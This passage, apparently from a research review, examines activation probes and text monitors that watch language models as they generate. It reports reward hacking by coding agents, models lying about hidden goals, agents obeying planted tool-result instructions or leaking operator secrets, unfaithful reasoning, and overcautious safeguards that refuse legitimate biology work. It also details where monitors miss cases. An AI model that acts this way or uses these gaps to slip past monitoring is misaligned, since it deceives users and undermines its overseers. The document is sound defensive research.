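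uₜ = highest value of φ(h) over tokens 1 to t, taken separately for each feature

score at token t = sigmoid(w·uₜ + b)

The full version does this for up to 14 layers and combines the results. In a small example with two features, weights of 4 and −2, and b = 0, the score develops like this:

| Token | Features at this token | Highest so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.86 |
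| 2 | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.80 |

The recorded values can only rise, but one of the weights is negative, so the score can fall when the model shows signs that it will refuse. A second classifier then uses features of the score's whole curve, such as its final value, peak and largest drop, to predict whether the response will be harmful.

The running-maximum probe had an average AUROC of 0.925 across the seven models and four ways of preparing the training data, compared with 0.720 for a probe that read only the last token. The highest single AUROC was 0.974, from a probe that used a running average. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, predicting from the reasoning text, scored between 0.685 and 0.878.

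The results were much weaker on the cases that matter most here, in which the reasoning looked safe but the response was harmful. Chrabąszcz and colleagues collected 508 of these cases. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of safe responses. At that rate, the rarer harmful responses are, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms. The running-maximum probe caught 38.4% of the 508 cases, and the classifier that read the whole curve caught 42.1%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Both did far better than flagging at random, which would catch 5%, but they missed more than half of the cases.

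An overall AUROC can hide such a result because it is an average. Suppose a test has 100 harmful responses, of which 75 follow openly harmful reasoning and 25 follow reasoning that looks safe. If the probe's AUROC is 0.99 for the open cases and 0.83 for the hidden ones, its overall AUROC is

0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.83 = 0.95

If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate would catch about 95% of the open cases and about 38% of the hidden ones. That is 81 of the 100 harmful responses overall, but it misses most of the hidden ones. A text monitor could catch most of the open cases anyway.

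Easy comparisons also raise the AUROC. Many safe responses follow harmless requests, and a probe can distinguish these from harmful responses using little more than the request. The classifier that used the curve had an average AUROC of 0.906 after 5% of the reasoning and only 0.944 after all of it. As with Chan and colleagues' probe, much of the signal seems to come from the prompt.

The 508 cases may also overstate the problem. A language model called WildGuard labelled both the reasoning and the responses, and its mistakes tend to end up in this group, because a safe response wrongly marked as harmful looks like a contradiction when the reasoning was also safe. In one published example, a user asked for prank call ideas. The model reasoned that the ideas should be harmless, then suggested pretending to be a stranded hiker who needs help. WildGuard marked this response as harmful, but the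 case is mild, and the model may just have chosen a poor joke.

In another example, a model was asked to simulate abusive messages for research on cyberbullying. It planned to make them realistic without including harmful content, but then wrote messages that encouraged suicide. The model may have turned to harmful content only when it began writing the response. If so, a probe that reads activations only during the prompt and reasoning would have had little to detect. A monitor that also reads activations during the final answer might catch such a case before the user sees the whole answer.

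Unfamiliar data may also explain some of the probe's weakness, since the probe did worse overall on Aegis, one of the two prompt sets. Recall on the openly harmful cases at the same threshold would help distinguish these explanations.

### Reward hacking

Coding agents sometimes score highly on a task without doing what the developer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent told to solve a problem itself may copy a known solution from memory. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) found this in 50% to 96% of runs across three open-weight models and three agent benchmarks. Goodfire, which sells tools for interpreting models, reports that probes can detect it from activations.

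The researchers began with simple synthetic examples of code. They calculated the model's average activations with and without reward hacking, and used the difference between them as a direction. To check what the direction represents, they looked for the passages of internet text that activated it most strongly. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on a speed test without being fast in ordinary use. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back again, but used a faint pattern in the image to hide information it would need later.

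These passages support Goodfire's claim that the direction represents a general idea of gaming a measure, since neither resembles the code from which the direction was derived. But they are about other people and programs that cheat. An agent that reads about cheating, or reasons that it shouldn't special-case a test, might activate the same direction while behaving properly. To validate an alarm, researchers need to test it on such honest runs as well as on runs with confirmed hacks.

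According to Goodfire, the probes catch some hacks that text monitors reading the chain of thought miss, and they work on data well beyond what they were trained on. The hacks that only the probes catch are the ones that would justify reading activations, because when an agent writes openly that it is looking for the hidden tests, a probe alarm adds no information. Goodfire suggests pausing a run to stop a hack in progress, and using the alarms to find impossible tasks or badly designed training environments that encourage cheating.

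### Turning activations into readable text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, unlike every probe in this section, don't require someone to choose in advance which property to detect. One model describes an activation in English, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

A developer could produce such passages at several points in the reasoning and give them to a text monitor along with the chain of thought. The monitor would look for anything important that appears in the passages but not in the reasoning, such as a planted hint or a suspicion that the task is a test. This is closer to the proposed comparison than a probe with a fixed label is, and a person could read the passage to see what caused the alarm.

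The reconstruction is a built-in check that a passage carries information about the activation, but a passage could allow a close reconstruction and still contain a false detail. Anthropic found that Claude seemed to suspect a test during coding tasks without saying so in its output. The finding has some outside support, because the same signs appeared far less often in real conversations. But nobody can check directly what Claude suspected in a given run, so the rate of false passages is hard to measure.

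Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a related tool, an activation oracle, on cases where they did know the truth. This is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing the text they came from. The researchers gave it activations from the eight models with hidden goals and asked, "Did the assistant respond truthfully?" Its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.91 for the axial probe, and it caught a median of 43% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 2%.

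Those scores come from ranking the probabilities that the oracle gave to "Yes" and "No". On five of the eight models, it usually gave "Yes" the higher probability even for lies, though by a smaller margin than for honest denials. A monitor that relied on the oracle's written answer would have accepted most of those lies as true.

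## Running a probe while the model generates

Most of the probes described so far scored completed text. A live monitor has to score output as the model generates it and decide at each check whether to let the model continue. Its designers have to choose which layers and tokens to read, how to combine the readings, how often to compare the result with the threshold, and what a stop should interrupt.

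### One output, token by token

When the model answers the cancer question with the planted hint for fish, the monitor copies the activations it needs from each chosen layer as soon as that layer has processed a token. The activations are ready before the software picks the next token, so a probe that reads every token can stop the model before it writes another.

Google's Gemini probes read one layer from the middle of the model. Anthropic's probe for jailbreaks reads every layer, because Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that probes reading fewer layers let more attacks through. Reading every layer still takes little compute. They calculate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

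A developer could also run many probes at once. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 small probes inside vLLM, a program for serving language models, and the model kept 97% to 98% of its normal throughput. Each probe depends on a few yes-or-no features of the activations. The software records whether each feature is active at the latest token, has been active at any token, or has been active at least twice, so it doesn't need to store earlier tokens' activations.

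The loop below combines parts that developers have mostly tested separately:

```
state = empty
for each new token:
    h = activations at the chosen layers
    state = update(state, h)
    if the token ends a sentence or ends the reasoning:
        if score(state) > threshold:
            verdict = text_monitor(prompt, reasoning so far)
            if verdict is "contradicted":
                stop
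            if verdict is "not mentioned" and the reasoning has ended:
                withhold the answer
```

The loop stops the model at the end of a sentence that denies using the hint, but it counts the hint as omitted only after the reasoning ends.

The point at which the stop takes effect determines what it can still prevent:

| Point of the stop | What it prevents | What it comes too late for |
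|---|---|---|
| After the prompt | All reasoning and the answer | Almost nothing |
| During the reasoning | The remaining reasoning and the answer | The compute used so far |
| Just before the answer | The answer | The compute for the whole chain of thought |
| During the answer | The rest of the answer | Anything the user has already read |

For an agent, the monitor should also run just before each tool call, because software can withhold text but often can't restore a deleted file.

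The text monitor is the slow part of the loop. If it takes two seconds and the model writes 50 tokens a second, the model will write another 100 tokens before the check finishes. The software can pause the model during the check, which delays the output, or let it continue and hold back the new text.

### Combining the readings

Let zₜ = w·hₜ + b be a linear probe's output at token t, before the sigmoid. After n tokens, the monitor must combine n such outputs into one score. For attention pooling, let aₜ = q·hₜ, which determines token t's weight in Boppana and colleagues' attention probe.

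| Pooling | Score after n tokens | What happens as the text grows |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | zₙ | Earlier readings have no effect |
| Average | (1/n) Σ zₜ | Each reading counts for less |
| Maximum | Highest zₜ so far | The score can only rise |
| Attention | Σ exp(aₜ) zₜ / Σ exp(aₜ) | Informative tokens lose weight, but more slowly |

Suppose an output has 20 telling tokens near the start, each with z = 4 and a = 3. Every other token has z = −1 and a = 0. The scores then develop like this:

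| Tokens so far | Last token | Average | Maximum | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1 | 0.0 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | −1 | −0.9 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | −1 | −1.0 | 4 | −0.8 |

With a threshold of 0, attention pooling flags the output at 1,000 tokens but not at 10,000. Taking the maximum flags it at any length, but would also flag a harmless output with a single abnormally high reading. A 10,000-token text has a hundred times as many chances of such a reading as a 100-token text.

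Attention pooling looks expensive to run live, because each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows that the software only has to keep two numbers, the current score A and the sum Z of all the exp(aₜ). When a token arrives, it adds the new exp(a) to Z and computes

β = exp(a) / Z

new A = A + β(z − A)

If A is 0.2, Z is 9, and the new token has a = 0 and z = 4.2, then Z becomes 10, β is 0.1, and A rises to 0.6.

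Anthropic's probe uses a compromise between the last token's score and the average score. In training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that a single outlier couldn't flag a whole conversation. In live use, they instead use a moving average, which gives recent tokens the most weight and requires storing only one number.

They also had to train the probe on labels that each cover a whole conversation. If a conversation turns harmful in its last paragraph, a simple training method penalises the probe for scoring the harmless opening as harmless. Their method weights each token by the exponential of its smoothed score. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

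The best way to pool across tokens depends on where the signal appears. In 2025, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a wrong answer could cause real harm. Averaging and attention worked better than taking the maximum or using only the last token, probably because the stakes depend on the whole context. For hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin's results suggest that it is better to read single tokens right after the prompt and right before the answer.

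Checking an output repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, however the probe's scores are pooled. If each check wrongly flags 5% of acceptable text and the checks are independent, ten checks produce a false alarm in 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of acceptable outputs, and twenty checks in 64%, as Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. Successive checks of one chain of thought cover much of the same text, so the real rate is probably lower. Developers can avoid the problem by setting the threshold based on the highest score each complete output reaches, using the same schedule of checks as in live use.

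A threshold set in this way can be too high to catch anything. In one of Gao's tests, an agent read malicious instructions planted in a tool's results and made ten attempts at each case. The probe distinguished the attempts where the agent obeyed from the others with an AUROC of 0.92. Gao then chose a threshold meant to raise false alarms in at most 5% of cases, counting all ten attempts. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases where the agent obeyed at least once.

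### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind's researchers ran into the dilution problem when they built probes for Gemini. These probes are meant to detect attempts to use the model for cyberattacks, not unfaithful reasoning. The published tests cover only prompts, and the researchers didn't investigate whether a probe could flag an output partway through.

The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. They made the long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or within a similar amount of code.

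| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a linear score | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The averaging probe missed only 14% of attacks in short prompts, so length was the main reason for its failure.

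MultiMax replaces the weighted average with a maximum. A small network first turns each token's activations into a new list y. The probe then scores every token in several ways, each with its own weights v, keeps the highest result for each, and adds these up:

score = Σₖ (highest vₖ·yₜ over all tokens t)

If the highest results are 2.0 and 1.5, the score is their sum, 3.5, whether the two tokens are next to each other or half a million tokens apart. But using maxima also means that a few outliers can raise the score. A version that scored each token in 20 ways caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

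The researchers chose the windowed design for their further experiments. It takes an attention-weighted average over every ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest, so a single outlier has less effect and text elsewhere can't dilute a strong passage. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

A chain of thought is much shorter than a million tokens, but the same dilution can occur if a model mentions its real motive in only one sentence of a long deliberation. A probe that reads only the position just before the answer wouldn't help if the signal has faded by then. A monitor for unfaithful reasoning may therefore need one probe with windowed pooling and another that reads single positions.

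### Consulting a language model only when needed

A cascade is a series of monitors in which a cheap one screens everything and passes selected cases to a more expensive one. In Google's version, the software accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and consults a language model if the score falls in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain.

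McKenzie and colleagues passed a fixed share of cases, those with probe scores closest to the median, to a language model and averaged the two monitors' predictions. This worked better than either monitor alone. Even a small language model that did worse than the probe improved the result, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

The researchers' probe made mistakes that show why its results need a second check. It marked a remark about taking a food delivery out through the emergency exit as high-stakes, although the researchers had removed training examples that were easy to classify from words like "emergency". Jokes about serious topics lowered its score, and it made errors on serious content surrounded by harmless text. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught about 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for Llama 70B prompted to do the same task. A probe for unfaithful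 reasoning could make similar mistakes, for instance by reacting to a question about hints when the prompt contains no hints.

Anthropic's cascade passes on only high scores. In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Thus fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's alarms would have led to a refusal. For these cases, the final score is

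0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

A monitor for unfaithful reasoning has to keep the probe and text scores separate rather than average them as Anthropic's cascade does. Averaging makes sense in the cascade because both monitors estimate whether the conversation is harmful. In the proposed loop, the probe estimates whether the model used the hint, and the text monitor checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose the probe scores 3 and a text classifier scores −4 because the reasoning looks clean. The weighted sum is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15, so with a threshold of 0 the monitor would raise no alarm, even though it is meant to find cases where strong internal evidence appears alongside clean text.

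### Stopping early or late

Stopping after 200 tokens of a 4,000-token chain of thought saves 95% of the reasoning compute. But the monitor has little evidence by then, and in the hint experiments the probes did worse when run before the reasoning than after it. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with chains of thought that never reach an answer. After 50 tokens, a probe predicted which chains these would be with an AUROC of 0.615, its best result across the nine points tested.

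Evidence of a failure is stronger early in generation when the cause is already in the text. In one kind of attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply so that they already comply with the request, and the model continues from there. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes a probe that reads the next few tokens and, if its score is above 0.5, halts the model and substitutes a refusal. This probe and a second one on the prompt together stopped about 97% of attacks on a Llama model but only 62% on a Mistral model.

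AUROC doesn't measure when an alarm comes. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) measured this timing for a failure with a clear starting point, in which the model begins to repeat itself and continues until it reaches the token limit. They set each monitor to flag about 5% of healthy responses. On Apertus 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began, depending on the probe. On Mistral 7B, it came 44 to 108 tokens after the repetition began. A rule that flagged any response reaching the token limit had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on all three models, although its alarm always came after the model had finished.

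The method requires someone to mark the token where the failure begins. This would work for a false statement, but an omitted hint has no such token, especially if the hint slightly biases many sentences. Researchers could instead report recall at fixed points in the chain of thought, using one threshold for all the checks.

Finding the point where ordinary reasoning goes wrong is also difficult. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for the step after which Qwen3 could no longer solve a hard math problem. They cut wrong chains of thought at many points, had the model continue several times from each cut, and counted how often it reached the correct answer. They defined the failing step as the first one after which the success rate never again rose above 10%.

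Suppose the success rates after each of six steps are 60%, 50%, 0%, 25%, 0% and 0%. The failing step is the fifth, because the model partly recovered after the third. At step 3, a live monitor can't show whether the model will recover. Even a perfect reading of the activations may not be enough to predict this, because the next steps depend partly on which tokens the software randomly samples.

Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that uses only the chain's length. With L steps, it predicts

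failing step = round(f × (L − 1))

where f is a fraction fitted on other problems. The typical failing step came about 70% of the way through for the 4-billion-parameter model. With f = 0.7, the rule picks step 14 in a chain of 21 steps. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two steps of the failing one.

On the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained specifically to find the failing step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs, even though it read the whole chain, which a live monitor can't do. The rule also needs the final length, so neither method could run live as it stands. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the only probe tested did worse than the rule in all five runs.

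Detecting wrong answers was more successful. Another probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a classifier using simple features of the text. But at a cutoff of 0.5, the probe rated 81% of the larger model's chains with a failing step as probably correct.

The activations may still contain the information despite these results. Each cut was labeled from only 4 to 16 continuations, and for about half of the chains, the reading meant for the last step came from an earlier one. Averaging five probes also beat the length rule under one of two training set-ups. But a developer who wants to stop a model when its reasoning fails has no tested probe that can reliably find that moment, and any new probe should first have to beat the length rule.

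### Halting from the text alone

The text-only monitor in *Beyond Content Safety* did much better at a related task. It prompts a language model with a list of nine kinds of error, such as a calculation mistake, a loop or a premature conclusion. On 450 flawed chains of thought, the best version found the first faulty step 87% of the time, compared with 68% for a model trained to score steps in mathematics. It wrongly flagged two of 193 correct chains, or about 1%.

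The 87% can't be compared with the probes' results because the two studies define a faulty step differently. Human readers labelled the errors for the text monitor, so every error was visible in the text. In Subhnil and colleagues' study, the failing step may contain no visible mistake, and the model may later correct a mistake that is visible.

In one attack, which closely resembles a hint test, the attacker plants a wrong answer in the prompt before the model solves a school mathematics problem. This led DeepSeek-V3.2 to a wrong answer in 30% of cases, and the monitor reduced this to 3%. A model usually has to miscalculate or skip the working to get such a problem wrong, and a reader can see either. But in a multiple-choice question about diet, the model can support the planted answer with true sentences, so a check for errors would flag nothing.

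The monitor was also weakest at finding omissions. When the reasoning left out a condition stated in the problem, the best version located the error only 42% of the time, even though it was given the problem.

The monitor runs alongside the model, so it doesn't have to add much time. Under one attack, total time was 4% longer than for a normal response. Under another, which traps the model in a loop, the monitor cut the time from more than 428 seconds to less than 4.

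The text monitor starts a check only when the model writes a blank line. In one case, a model looped without writing a blank line, so the monitor received the whole loop as one step. By then the model had run for 42 seconds, and the check added another 8 seconds. A probe that reads every token doesn't depend on formatting. A developer could fix the text monitor by having it also start a check after a fixed number of tokens.

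## False alarms and what they cost

A monitor that stops bad outputs also stops some acceptable ones. If bad outputs are rare, it can stop far more acceptable outputs than bad ones, even when its false-positive rate looks low.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs and 100 of them are bad. This base rate of 0.1% is an assumption, because nobody knows how often models in ordinary use produce seriously misleading reasoning. Suppose also that the monitor has a false-positive rate of 5% and a recall of 40%, about what Chrabąszcz and colleagues' probes achieved on harmful answers that followed safe-looking reasoning. Then

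true alarms = 100 × 0.40 = 40

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995

Only 0.8% of the alarms are true. A reviewer would read about 125 acceptable outputs for each bad one, and 60 bad outputs would still get through. For half the alarms to be true, the monitor could raise only 40 false ones, a false-positive rate of about 0.04% (40 / 99,900).

The same monitor looks better if bad outputs are more common:

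| Assumed base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | False-positive rate at which half would be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 | 4,995 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 400 | 4,950 | 7.5% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 4,750 | 30% | 2.1% |

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because recall falls too. Suppose the scores of good and bad outputs follow bell curves of equal width. A probe that catches 40% of bad outputs at a false-positive rate of 5% would then catch only about 2.5% of them at a rate of 0.04%. It would still raise 40 false alarms while catching just two or three bad outputs.

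Lowering the threshold to catch more also raises more false alarms. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) tested probes for mistakes in how models call external tools. At thresholds that caught 90% of the mistakes, the probes also flagged an average of about 34% of correct calls on models with 70 billion parameters, and 50% to 60% on models with about 8 billion. In the example above, a rate of 34% would mean almost 34,000 false alarms for 90 true ones.

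### How repeated checks add up

An agent may take 100 steps to finish a task, and a monitor that can stop it at any step has 100 chances to be wrong. With a false-positive rate of 1% per step and independent errors, the share of honest runs it stops is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Errors within a run usually aren't independent. An agent reading documents about fraud might get high scores at many steps, while an agent formatting a spreadsheet never does. Suppose each run lasts 100 steps, and 10% of honest runs have a false-positive rate of 10% per step while the rest have none. The average is still 1% per step, but the monitor stops only about 10% of honest runs. Gao points out that a developer who doesn't know how the errors cluster can say very little about how many honest runs the monitor will stop. An average rate of 1% over 100 steps could mean stopping anywhere from 1% to 100% of them.

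*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured how much clustering helps in practice. An agent running on Qwen3-32B held a secret, such as a software credential, which its operator had told it never to share. A second agent asked for the secret repeatedly, for up to 20 rounds. Before each reply or tool call, a linear probe read the model's activations and predicted whether the agent was about to reveal the secret.

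The probe caught 31 of 38 leaks, but only 24% of its alarms were real. This fits the pattern in the table, since leaks made up about 2% of the steps it scored. In runs where the agent never gave in, the probe flagged 5.5% of steps. These runs had a median of 23 scored steps, so independent errors at the intended rate of 5% would have stopped about 69% of them. Because the errors clustered, the monitor would have stopped fewer of these runs, but still 59%.

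As with repeated checks of a single output, the remedy is to set the threshold from the highest score in each complete run, using honest runs that played no part in training the probe. This accounts for clustering automatically, because each run counts once however many of its steps would have raised an alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, give a simple rule for choosing the threshold. If k of the n honest runs would trigger an alarm, the threshold is acceptable when

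(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target rate

With 99 honest runs and a target false alarm rate of 5%, at most four of those runs may trigger an alarm. The calculation adds 1 to allow for the next run, which nobody has seen.

A more cautious method divides the false-alarm target evenly among the checks, so a 5% target over 100 steps allows 0.05% at each step. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) considers this method and two others for image generators. It works however the errors are correlated, but it leaves much of the allowance unused when they cluster. It also needs about 2,000 honest runs to set a threshold at the 0.05% level, whereas the whole-run rule can set one for a 5% target with 19.

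Schirmer and colleagues' rule keeps the false-alarm rate within the target on average, but an unlucky set of calibration runs can still produce a threshold that exceeds it. Gao calculates that a developer who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5% needs at least 59 independent honest runs. By the same formula, the 0.04% rate from the example would require about 7,500.

Schirmer and colleagues tested their thresholds on mathematics solutions and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, and false alarms stayed within the target. Their scores came mainly from separate language models, but the method would work the same way with a probe's scores. They also compared it with *E-valuator* (2025), a statistical test that accumulates evidence over the steps and limits the chance of ever rejecting a successful run, whatever its length. On the mathematics problems,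 *E-valuator* caught more wrong solutions but much later. The single threshold raised its correct alarms about halfway through on average, so stopping at the alarm cuts off more of the run.

All of these guarantees depend on live runs resembling the calibration runs. In one of Gao's tests, thresholds meant to raise false alarms in at most 10% of cases did so in 19% to 20%. Raghav set a threshold on the runs used to train the probe, aiming to stop about 5% of honest runs, but it stopped 29%. When he chose the threshold on the test runs themselves, it gave the intended rate, which users could tolerate, but the probe caught only 10 of the 38 leaks, about a third as many as before.

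### When a stop is worth its cost

How many false alarms are too many depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the current output is bad, C the cost of stopping a good output, and L the cost of letting a bad one through. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, because it is a mistake only if the output is good. Continuing has an expected cost of pL. Stopping is therefore better when

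pL > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

The costs in this table are invented, and only their ratios matter:

| Output | C | L | Stop when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A film recommendation | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A medical answer | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| An agent about to delete files that have no backup | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |

A biased film recommendation wastes about as much of the user's time as a needless interruption. A misleading medical answer can do real harm, but withholding a sound one may lead the patient to delay treatment. A false alarm before a deletion delays it only for the moment it takes to ask the user.

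With the monitor from the first example, an output that triggers an alarm has a 0.8% chance of being bad, and one that doesn't has a 0.06% chance. A monitor is useful only when the cutoff falls between these two probabilities. Here, an alarm would justify pausing the deletion, but not withholding the medical answer or the recommendation. If the harm from losing the files were 2,000 instead of 200, the cutoff would be 0.05%. The software should then ask before every deletion, and the monitor would make no difference.

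The rule needs a calibrated probability, meaning that one in five outputs with p = 20% is bad. A probe's raw score usually isn't calibrated, because researchers often train probes on equal numbers of good and bad examples. A score of 0.95 then means 95% only when half of all outputs are bad. Developers can correct the score by converting it to odds and multiplying by the odds of a bad output in real use. A score of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. If 0.1% of outputs are bad, the odds of a bad output are 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are 19 to 999, a probability of about 1.9%. This is well below the 9% cutoff, but a developer who put the raw 0.95 into the rule would withhold the medical answer.

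### Costs in deployed systems

The measured costs come from systems that look for misuse or dangerous actions, not for unfaithful reasoning. The closest to the proposed monitor is Anthropic's cascade, Constitutional Classifiers++, which looks for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with three designs that don't use a probe:

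| Design | Compute cost relative to the oldest design | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the prompt and the response | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The probe greatly reduced the extra compute the system needs, but it didn't lower the refusal rate. Anthropic puts the extra compute at about 1%. The first published version of the oldest design added 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

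A refusal rate of 0.05% means 50 refusals per 100,000 queries. Some of these may have been correct, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%, close to the 0.04% that the example required. This is encouraging, but the rate is low because the second classifier overrules nearly all of the probe's alarms. Requests for help with weapons are also easier to define and label than unfaithful reasoning.

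Added delay is a minor cost as long as the probe works alone. Gao measured the time needed to copy one layer's activations from a 7-billion-parameter model. He found no detectable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and 0.067% when it handled eight together. (This doesn't include running the probe.)

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning. A fast check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, and adding a slower check of the flagged actions cut this to 0.4%. But the slower check also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

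If each checked action has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, about a third of sessions with 100 checked actions would have at least one. Anthropic writes that ending the session at every false alarm would be a serious problem for long tasks. The software instead blocks the single action and tells the agent why, so after a false alarm the agent usually only has to retry once. This lowers C in the stopping rule, which justifies acting on weaker evidence.

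A second check doesn't always help this much. Raghav tried stopping the agent only when both the probe and a text monitor raised an alarm, at the same rate of false stops per run. The best pairing caught 9 of the 38 leaks, one fewer than the probe alone. The text monitors received the same input as the probe and missed most leaks at such strict thresholds, so requiring both to raise an alarm discarded correct alarms.

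Human reviewers also make mistakes, especially if most alarms are false. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among the ordinary ones, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. If reviewers did as badly on the 40 true alarms in the first example, they would recognise about five.

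The testers were working in a practice environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. People also pay more attention when a question seems worth answering. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. A monitor that rarely raised an alarm might get similar attention, but one that raised 125 false alarms for every correct one probably wouldn't.

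Anthropic has also deliberately accepted a very high false-positive rate. When it launched Claude Fable 5, its classifiers sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected this to frustrate legitimate users but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. In the stopping rule, this corresponds to a very large L, which pushes the cutoff close to zero. An update in August 2026 cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

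False alarms also lower benchmark scores. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, triggered a safety refusal and switched to a weaker model partway through. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, compares two releases of a later model that differ only in their safeguards. On a newer version of the benchmark, the model scored 55.8% with the standard safeguards and 60.9% with the looser ones that Anthropic gives to trusted users.

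### Correct alarms on harmless outputs

A monitor can also correctly detect unfaithful reasoning and still stop an output that didn't need stopping, for instance when a model recalls a correct answer and then writes a derivation it didn't use. Such cases may be common. Of the 340 unfaithful chains among the human-labelled ones that Angdembay and colleagues analysed, 107 led to correct answers, all of which would have been withheld by a perfect detector that stopped every unfaithful chain.

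Those 340 chains were about 26% of the total, and at that base rate about three quarters of the example monitor's alarms would be true. A developer could therefore make a monitor look far more accurate by defining unfaithful reasoning broadly, even though it would stop just as many harmless outputs.

The stopping rule can take this into account. Let p now be the probability that the reasoning is unfaithful, and h the share of unfaithful outputs that would do harm. The probability of harm is then ph, and stopping is better when

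p > C / (h(C + L))

If one in five unfaithful medical answers is harmful, the cutoff rises from 9% to 45%. At the same rate, the cutoff for the film recommendation rises from 50% to 250%. Since a probability can't exceed 100%, the software should never stop a film recommendation for unfaithful reasoning alone.

Raghav's probe had a similar weakness. When the agent shared the secret right after reading it, the probe flagged nearly every case, whether or not the operator's rules allowed sharing. It detected that the agent was about to share the secret, but not whether that was allowed. It did somewhat better in other situations, flagging 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones.

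An average false-positive rate also doesn't show which users get the most false alarms. If 90% of users have a rate of 2% and the other 10% have a rate of 32%, the average is 5%. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their language-model classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of general conversations, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. In one of Gao's tests, a text-based monitor had a false-positive rate of 2.7% overall and 14.3% on tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, though that gap is based on only two false alarms.

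False alarms from a monitor for unfaithful reasoning would probably affect a different group of users. People with hard questions would get more of them if the monitor's probe partly detects uncertainty, and people with easy factual questions would if the monitor treats early commitment to an answer as a warning sign. People who run agents on long tasks would get more false alarms than people who ask single questions, unless the developer calibrates the monitor on runs of similar length.

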